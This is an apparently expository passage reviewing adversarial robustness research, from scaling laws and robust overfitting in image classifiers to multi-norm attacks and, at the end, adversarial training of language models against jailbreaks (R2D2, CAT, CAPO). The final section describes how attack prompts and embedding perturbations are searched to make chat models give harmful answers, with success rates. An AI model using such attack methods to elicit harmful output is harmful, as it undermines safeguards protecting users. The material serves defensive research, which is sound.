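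Network size has a smaller effect, and one that fades. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained four networks with a million synthetic images each. The number of weights follows from each network's architecture:

| Network | Weights | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
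| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 88.50% | 64.58% |

The last step adds more than half as many weights again for 0.38 points.

The current leader used both routes, with about 366 million weights, eight times as many as the WideResNet-34-10 behind Mądry and colleagues' entry, and 300 million synthetic training images. Classifying one image of 32 by 32 pixels takes it about 53 billion multiplications. Training on an image with a ten-step attack takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. By this rough calculation, training once on each of the 300 million images with such an attack would take about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, or about four months on a graphics card that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

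### Where scaling seems to lead

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that network, asked how far this approach can go. They varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from all three. Researchers had long fitted such formulas for ordinary training, but these were the first for adversarial training.

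The fits suggested that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8 with about 79 million weights, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the 267-million-weight network from 2023, and used 20% less computation in training and 70% less to classify each image.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise more and more slowly and level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not a practical way to go far beyond their own result. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates well past the networks they trained, but the table of network sizes above already shows the slowdown.

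They also ran a small test with people, using attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer show the class on the label. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a change of 8 levels per colour value can sometimes make an unclear animal look like a different one. This weakens the common assumption that changes within the usual budget never alter the right answer, which matters in the dispute over whether robustness must reduce accuracy. About 10 of the 26 percentage points missing from the leader's robust accuracy may therefore be out of reach for any classifier.

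### Robust overfitting

Extra images help so much partly because adversarial training overfits badly without them. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Adversarial training usually runs for many epochs at a high learning rate, which then drops sharply. Robust accuracy on test images jumps just after the first drop and then declines for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary networks show little of this decline, and practitioners often train them well past the point where they fit the training data.

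The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that no other remedy, used alone, clearly improved on it, and that it could account for most of the gains newer training methods had reported over plain PGD training. The leaderboard is consistent with this. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network reaches 53.42% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. However, the early-stopped network is also twice as wide as the other two.

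*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces robust overfitting to a minority of the training images, whereas Pang and colleagues had suggested that it comes from a flaw in the usual definition of robust error. Lee, Lee and colleagues rated each CIFAR-10 image by how often the network misclassified it during training, and followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest separately. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit adversarial versions of the hard images, and robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. The effect was stronger at larger perturbation budgets.

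In logistic regression, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is its margin. If an attack lowers every margin by 0.4, this factor rises from 0.018 to 0.027 for an easy example with a margin of 4, and from 0.38 to 0.48 for a hard one with a margin of 0.5. The second increase is more than ten times as large. Adversarial training therefore concentrates even more than ordinary training on the examples closest to the boundary.

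Several experiments suggest that the network memorises these images without learning anything useful from them:

- A network trained on all the images classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest correctly under attack. A network that had never seen them got almost none right. Easy images showed no such contrast.
- Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% test accuracy, nearly as good as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, compared with 39.56% for the easiest.
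- Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy, so the correct labels had not been helping.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing more than about a fifth of the training set made robustness worse again, and the best cut-off depended on the budget.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but soften the labels of the hard ones. Normally the training target is a probability of 1 for the correct class. Their method lowers this target in proportion to the image's difficulty. If the hardest image gets a target of 0.8, for instance, an image of medium difficulty gets 0.9 and the easiest keeps 1. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Spreading the same total softening evenly over all images gave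 only 51.99%, so most of the gain came from softening the harder images more.

These figures come from a strong attack related to AutoAttack, because PGD can overestimate the robustness of models trained with softer labels. On SVHN, the method raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack, so much of the apparent gain came from the weakness of the PGD test.

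Other remedies also replace hard labels with softer targets, or average the network's weights during training. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, three earlier methods reached between 52.84% and 53.49%, while Lee and colleagues' method reached 53.98%, or 55.91% with weight averaging. The method's benefit shrinks when the training is already strong. It added only 0.55 points, from 57.26% to 57.81%, to a method that also uses unlabelled images. Adding good synthetic images has so far made a much larger difference, probably in part because a network that sees each image only a few times has less chance to memorise it.

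### The loss of clean accuracy

A paper on a new defence normally reports the clean and robust accuracy of the defended model, but not those of the same network without the defence. VanillaBench adds this comparison for the 186 robust models on the four tracks. Its author, Niklas Bunzel, searched public model collections and the papers that introduced the architectures for the published clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture as each model. He also compared each model with the best undefended classifier on record.

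Exact matches existed for only 90 of the models. Another 94 have approximate ones, such as a WideResNet-40-8 standing in for a WideResNet-70-16, and two have none. The average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points, are:

| Track | Models | All matches | Exact matches only | Against the best undefended model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
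| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The 17.5-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. One robust WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed loss of 20.21 points, which implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34%. That is the stand-in network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is a safer estimate, though it covers only ten models. Some of the paper's figure captions also conflict with its tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has less than 64% clean accuracy, but their average is 87.49%.

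The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024 on ImageNet, and from about 87% in 2018 to over 91% in 2024 on CIFAR-10. But the most robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, about 13 times as many as the best undefended classifier, which misclassifies 0.5%.

Even an exact match is only a match of architecture. Many recent robust networks were trained with millions of synthetic images, while their undefended counterparts usually had only the standard training set. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used the older published weights for the undefended networks instead of versions with improved training. An undefended network with the same data and a modern recipe would probably score higher, so for recent models the loss of clean accuracy may be larger than these averages.

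## Attacks of a kind the model was not trained on

Each RobustBench track tests models in one norm at one budget, usually the same ones that their training used. An attacker can choose another kind of change, and robustness often doesn't carry over. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD in a single norm and then attacked each of them in three norms, with budgets of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. The last column counts only images that survived every attack:

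| Trained against | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The $\ell_\infty$-trained network resists $\ell_2$ attacks almost as well as the $\ell_2$-trained one, but $\ell_1$ attacks reduce its accuracy to 16%. The $\ell_1$-trained network resists the $\ell_1$ version of PGD reasonably well but not $\ell_1$ attacks that use no gradients, so the attack used to train it was probably too weak.

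### Why an $\ell_\infty$ budget leaves gaps

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows every change inside a box around the image, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows every change inside a ball. With 3,072 colour values, and ignoring the limits on valid pixels, their volumes are

$$\text{box: } \Big(\tfrac{16}{255}\Big)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3694}, \qquad \text{ball: } \frac{\pi^{1536}}{1536!}\; 0.5^{3072} \approx 10^{-4390}$$

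The $\ell_\infty$ box has more than $10^{696}$ times the volume of the $\ell_2$ ball, but it doesn't contain the ball. A random point in the ball changes a typical value by about 2.3 levels. At about four-fifths of the points, though, at least one of the 3,072 values changes by more than 8, which puts the point outside the box. Most of those points are only slightly outside, which may be why $\ell_\infty$ training still helps against $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 12 can go much further outside the box, for example by moving 12 colour values from one end of their range to the other.

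Linear models show why $\ell_\infty$ training may not stop such concentrated changes. In these models, it penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. Suppose two models both have weights with an $\ell_1$ norm of 10, and so receive the same penalty. One spreads the weight evenly over all 3,072 input values, and the other puts it all on one value. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 shifts either model's score by 0.31. An $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 12 shifts the first model's score by only 0.04, but it can shift the second's by up to 10.

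Spatial and colour changes are outside the box because they change some pixel values by more than the 8 levels it allows. Moving a picture one pixel to the left changes some values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 levels, although the picture looks the same. Making every red area slightly more orange can change a large share of the values by more than 8 levels.

### A proof that some kinds of robustness conflict

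Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once (*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, 2019). They used a problem from Tsipras and colleagues that has many weak features and one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time. A small $\ell_\infty$ change can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, while an $\ell_1$ change of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1.

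After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an input of class 1 has a strong feature typical of class 1 and weak features typical of class −1. After the $\ell_1$ attack, an input of class −1 has exactly the same mixture. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. Its accuracies under these two particular attacks always add up to 100%, and under the worst attacks they can only be lower:

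$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty} + \text{accuracy}_{1} \le 100\%$$

The average is therefore at most 50%, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 5% under the $\ell_1$ attack.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They caution that these problems are much simpler than real data and that the results don't show the conflict is inevitable in practice.

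### Training on the average or the maximum

The obvious response is to train on several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image and tried two ways of using the results. If $x'_k$ is the image that attack $k$ produces, the two losses are

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, x'_k, y), \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_k\, L(\theta, x'_k, y)$$

The maximum matches an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. Both need one attack per kind of change, so computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

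They also needed a better $\ell_1$ attack. The standard $\ell_1$ step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so the attack needs very many steps. Their attack, SLIDE, instead changes a chosen percentage of the values, those with the largest gradients, at each step. Training with a fixed percentage produced networks that were not robust in general, so they drew the percentage at random for each attack.

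These are their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 in $\ell_1$:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Maximum | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

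Training on the maximum lowers accuracy by 5.3 points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 3.7 points against $\ell_1$ attacks, compared with training on each alone. This conflict is much milder than the one in the proof. The networks trained on both attacks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the drop appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

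Results were worse on MNIST, where training on the maximum over $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks left 52.4% accuracy against all three. Networks trained against a single norm had each reached at least 71.8% against attacks in that norm. The gap was partly due to gradient masking. A network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 78.1% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. Like Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it ignores pixel values below a threshold, so the gradients PGD follows don't show which black pixels an $\ell_2$ attack should raise above that threshold. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds.

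A network that resists each attack separately may also fail when an attacker combines them. Splitting the perturbation budget between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes gains nothing against a linear model, because the effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects. On CIFAR-10, this mixture lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The effects of rotations and $\ell_\infty$ changes don't average in this way. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change lowered the accuracy of networks trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

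### Choosing the norm at every step

Training on the maximum runs each attack separately and compares them only at the end. Maini and colleagues' method, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes the comparison at every step:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbation $\delta$.
2. From $\delta$, take one step for each norm: the signs of the gradient for $\ell_\infty$, the gradient itself for $\ell_2$, and a few of the largest entries for $\ell_1$.
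3. Project each result back into the allowed region for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

In symbols, with $v_p$ for the step and $\Pi_p$ for the projection in norm $p$,

$$\delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p}\; L(\theta, x + \delta_p, y), \qquad \delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big)$$

The search can start in one region and end in another, so it can find points that a separate attack in each norm would miss. All the candidate steps use the same gradient, so each round needs only one gradient calculation and a few extra evaluations of the loss.

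With the same network and budgets as in the first table, Maini and colleagues got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, MSD is 2.7 points less accurate against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but 31 points more accurate against all three attacks together. On MNIST it reached 58.4% against all three, compared with 42.1% for the maximum and 34.9% for the average. The maximum did better than the average on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is reliably better. Both were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried for the maximum gave more than 40% robust accuracy, whereas about 40% of the MSD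 runs gave more than 50%.

### MultiRobustBench

These experiments test attacks that the defender knew about. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models on a much wider set, and none of the models had trained on all of it. The benchmark has nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total:

- $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes
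- colour shifts
- two spatial attacks, one that moves pixels slightly (StAdv) and one that warps the image elastically
- two attacks on the image's JPEG encoding
- changes bounded by LPIPS, a learned distance between images that is closer to human perception than the norms are

Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so the score compares each model with a network trained for the specific attack:

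$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack}}$$

The highest average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since the score's denominator can't exceed 100%, even the best model by this measure had at most 3.3% accuracy on its worst attack, well below the 10% that random guessing would give. Spatial attacks were the hardest on average. No model averaged above 38.48 on elastic attacks or 50.35 on StAdv.

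Changes that improve robustness within one norm didn't always help against attacks of an unseen kind. Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes with LPIPS attacks, and the two smaller networks generally scored higher than the two larger ones. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but not the worst-case score, and training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case. The researchers suggest that large networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

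Worst-case robustness was still an open problem in 2026. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, ranks it first among five gaps in research on robustness evaluation, and reports a 23.5-point difference between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. This is a small review by one independent researcher, but its findings are consistent with the benchmark.

### A penalty for unforeseen attacks

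A defender can't train on an attack that nobody has thought of. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, add a penalty to direct adversarial training that is meant to extend its protection to larger threat models. For a known threat model $S$, where $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of $x$, they define the variation of the model's scores $h$ as

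$$V(h, S) = \mathbb{E} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in S(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(h(x'), y) + \lambda \max_{x_1, x_2 \in S(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Logit pairing compares the clean image with an adversarial one, but this penalty compares the two allowed images whose scores are furthest apart. PGD finds this pair by changing both images at the same time, so training needs a second search.

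The argument for it has two steps. First, moving from the known threat model $S$ to a larger one $T$ raises the average worst-case loss by at most a constant times $V(h, T)$. Second, the defender can't compute $V(h, T)$, but keeping $V(h, S)$ small may keep it small too. For a linear score with weights $w$, the variation is $0.063\,\|w\|_1$ over the $\ell_\infty$ box of 8/255 and $\|w\|_2$ over the $\ell_2$ ball of 0.5. Since $\|w\|_2$ is never larger than $\|w\|_1$, the second variation is guaranteed to be at most about 16 times the first, which is a loose bound. For deep networks it is unclear whether any such guarantee holds, although Dai and colleagues found the two variations to be roughly proportional in the ResNet-18 networks they measured.

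These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the trained attack is either $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 or $\ell_2$ at 0.5. Each of the last three columns counts images that survive both the trained attack and the unforeseen ones:

| Training | Clean | Trained attack | $\ell_\infty$ at 12/255 | StAdv | All unforeseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
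| $\ell_\infty$ with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| $\ell_2$ | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| $\ell_2$ with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The penalty raises accuracy against all the attacks together by 10 to 11 points. Over eight combinations of dataset, network and trained attack, accuracy under the trained attack rose in seven and fell by 1.9 points in the other. Clean accuracy fell in all eight, by 1.9 to 13.2 points. The colour attack had almost no effect on any of the CIFAR-10 networks beyond that of the trained attack, so most of the benefit on that dataset is against spatial changes and larger budgets.

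Choosing a broader training attack can make the penalty less important. When Dai and colleagues trained on LPIPS attacks with a budget of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, spatial and colour attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%. Doubling the LPIPS budget gave 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it, although clean accuracy was much lower, at about 72%. The network with the best worst-case score on MultiRobustBench, 3.30, combines LPIPS training with this penalty, but the same kind of training without it scores almost as high, at 3.04.

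### Adding new attacks after deployment

Another approach is to update the model whenever a new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) first trains a model on an initial attack and deploys it, and then fine-tunes it as further attacks become known. Both stages minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(P(x_i, y_i, h)),\, y_i\big)$$

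where $P$ is the attack. In the first stage it is the initial attack. Later, a rule picks $P$ for each image from the set of attacks known so far. The rule can choose the most damaging one, a random one or the newest.

Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo robustness to an old one, so the method adds a penalty on how far attacks can move the model's class scores. The cross-entropy loss can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the scores move. For example, if no known attack can move the scores by more than 0.5, none can raise the loss by more than about 0.71, and the losses under any two of these attacks can't differ by more than that. The penalty therefore encourages similar robustness to all known attacks.

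According to Talluri, the method retained more robustness to earlier attacks in tests on over 100 combinations of attacks, but it does not guarantee robustness to kinds of attack left out of training. The variation penalty is meant to protect a model before anyone knows about a new attack, whereas continual training mostly shortens the time the model stays vulnerable.

### $\ell_1$ attacks in 2026

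In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks from different kinds of training, including Maini and colleagues' MSD network. The table uses an $\ell_1$ budget of 4 and the $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. The success rate covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the last column follows from the two before it:

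| Training | Clean | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 90.1% | 28.5% | 64.4% |
| MSD, three norms | 81.7% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| $\ell_1$ | 87.1% | 8.7% | 79.5% |

Training on the matching norm still works best, and training on three norms comes second. The $\ell_\infty$ network does better than expected from the first table, but this budget is only a third of the one used there. That network is also a transformer, while the other three are residual networks, so the training attack may not explain the whole difference. The test attack used 100 steps from a single start, so a stronger one would probably lower all these accuracies.

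Shirian and colleagues then kept the total budget the same but limited how much any single value could change. Against the ordinary network, the attack kept 96% of its success with a limit of 16 levels per value. Against the $\ell_\infty$ network, it lost more than 5% of its success even with a limit of 64 levels. This fits the fact that $\ell_\infty$ training covers small changes to every value but not large changes to a few. The result depends partly on the attack, since SLIDE kept 97% of its success on the same network with a limit of 64 levels.

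### Large changes and physical objects

These tests cover small digital changes that are meant to leave the picture recognisable and mostly unremarkable. A visible patch is far outside their budgets. A 5-by-5-pixel sticker covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but if it changes each of its 75 colour values by half the range, the change has an $\ell_1$ norm of 37.5 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.3. The usual budgets are 12 and 0.5. Dai and colleagues mention patch attacks as a case where a defender who expects only imperceptible changes has no relevant knowledge, but their benchmark doesn't include any.

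None of the experiments used physical objects either. Someone who alters a road sign can't set pixel values directly, because the camera's distance and angle, the lighting and the printing all affect the image, but they can make changes as large as passers-by will tolerate. The benchmark also tests each kind of attack separately, although Tramèr and Boneh had already found that combining a rotation with small pixel changes does more damage than either alone. And it covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on large networks or ImageNet photographs would take too much computation.

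## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by a single level, but text has no such small steps. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only add, delete or replace them. Appending 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$ different endings, and gradient steps cannot move smoothly between them.

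It is also hard to say which changes should count as small. Deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) wrote in *FreeLB* that it was unclear how to replace words without changing the correct label unless people check the result, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

Language models also often fail in different ways from classifiers. A classifier chooses the wrong label, but a chat model can give dangerous instructions, and an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) can send a private file to a stranger. These models also write one token at a time, so the start of an answer doesn't determine the rest. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even though those tests don't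 show whether it could correct itself after an unsafe start.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The values in an embedding vary continuously, so gradients and norms work on them much as they do on pixels. Adversarial training can therefore leave the words alone and add a small perturbation to each embedding:

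$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token. The result usually matches no real word, so nobody could type such an attack.

Zhu and colleagues call this attacker strictly stronger than one limited to text, because it can make changes that no text can. But its budgets are too small for it to make every change that text can. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 141% of that length apart, so the perturbed embedding stays far closer to the original word than to an unrelated one.

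In experiments, whether this training helps against altered text depends on the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that rank documents or rate answers. Stronger training on word swaps consistently improved resistance to word swaps. Neither that training nor training on perturbed embeddings reliably helped against inserted content, and both sometimes made the models more vulnerable to it. Image classifiers also often fail against kinds of attack they were not trained on.

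### FreeLB and SMART

The early work used embedding perturbations to fine-tune models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Facebook had pretrained on large amounts of text, for classification tasks. FreeLB is a direct method. For a sentence with embeddings $X$ and label $y$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

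where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the part of the budget that the attack can reach in $t$ steps from a random start. Like Shafahi and colleagues' method for images, FreeLB gets the gradients for the perturbation and the weights from the same pass. But it updates the weights only after $K$ passes, with the average of their gradients, so the perturbations don't go out of date during the attack. This takes about $K$ times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

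SMART is a regularised method. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss and penalise the change in the model's output probabilities $p$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big[D\big(p(X)\,\|\,p(X+\delta)\big) + D\big(p(X+\delta)\,\|\,p(X)\big)\Big]$$

SMART uses the penalty from virtual adversarial training, but takes the KL divergence in both directions. The search for a perturbation takes one step and can change each value by at most 0.00001, so the penalty measures sensitivity very close to the original sentence, much as a gradient penalty does. SMART also keeps the model's outputs close to those it would give with a running average of its recent weights.

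Both papers used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. These are development-set scores for RoBERTa-large on four of them:

| Training | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 393,000 | 2,500 | 8,500 | 67,000 |
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 90.5 | 87.4 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 |

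In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. All the scores are for unaltered text. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but it raised these scores, especially on the small datasets, where overfitting is worst. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with small image datasets.

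SMART beat FreeLB on six of the eight tasks the papers share, but its lead of almost 4 points on RTE did not carry over to the test set. SMART scored 87.9 there and FreeLB 88.7, although FreeLB's entry combined seven models and SMART's was a single model. Some of SMART's gain also comes from its second ingredient rather than the penalty. With the smaller BERT-base model, SMART raised the RTE score from 63.5 to 71.2, and the second ingredient alone raised it to 70.8. On MNLI, most of the gain came from the penalty, which scored 85.4 on its own, compared with 84.5 for ordinary training and 85.6 for full SMART.

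The evidence about robustness is thinner. Zhu and colleagues measured how far an attack on the embeddings could raise the loss, and the rise was smallest after FreeLB on all three tasks they tested. On CoLA, plain PGD training left the model about 20 times as sensitive as ordinary training did. Jiang and colleagues found that SMART raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Neither test compares FreeLB and SMART under the same attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes regularisation for text as usually cheaper than adversarial training but sometimes less effective against targeted attacks.

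### Chat models: attack prompts or perturbed embeddings

A chat model has usually already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker looks for a prompt that makes it comply. Adversarial training then needs a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attack searches for the change $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely, and training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

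The first term pulls the model towards the safe answer and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. The last term is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, included to keep the model useful.

The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ makes no practical difference, but it improves the objective as much as reducing the probability from 1 to $10^{-10}$. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which the first two terms have almost no effect.

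R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real text for $\delta$. It generates attack prompts with an automated search that needs thousands of passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, keeps the same three terms but perturbs the embeddings with ten gradient steps:

| | R2D2 | CAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attack changes | Text | Embeddings |
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 |
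| Examples per weight update | 256 | 64 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 |

Per example, CAT is more than 100 times faster than R2D2. The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation over the whole of training matches the total for a variant called CAPO. The paper lists an even lower total for CAT, 234,000 passes, but that can't be right, because the attacks alone would take about a million passes for 780 updates on 64 examples each. CAT would still need less than a hundredth of R2D2's 166 million passes.

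CAPO replaces the three terms with one. Let $h$ be the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one in the new model under attack, minus the same log-odds in the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one by about 7.4, and the loss penalises larger increases. This keeps the model close to the original without requiring harmless conversations to train on.

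Resistance to perturbed embeddings extended to real attack prompts. On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model writes the prompts succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. The small model Phi-3-mini, trained with CAPO, resisted every attack in the main tests. Fine-tuning another model with the same loss but without perturbations gave no robustness. However, each test used only 40 harmful requests, and the same language-model attack still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and to text attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

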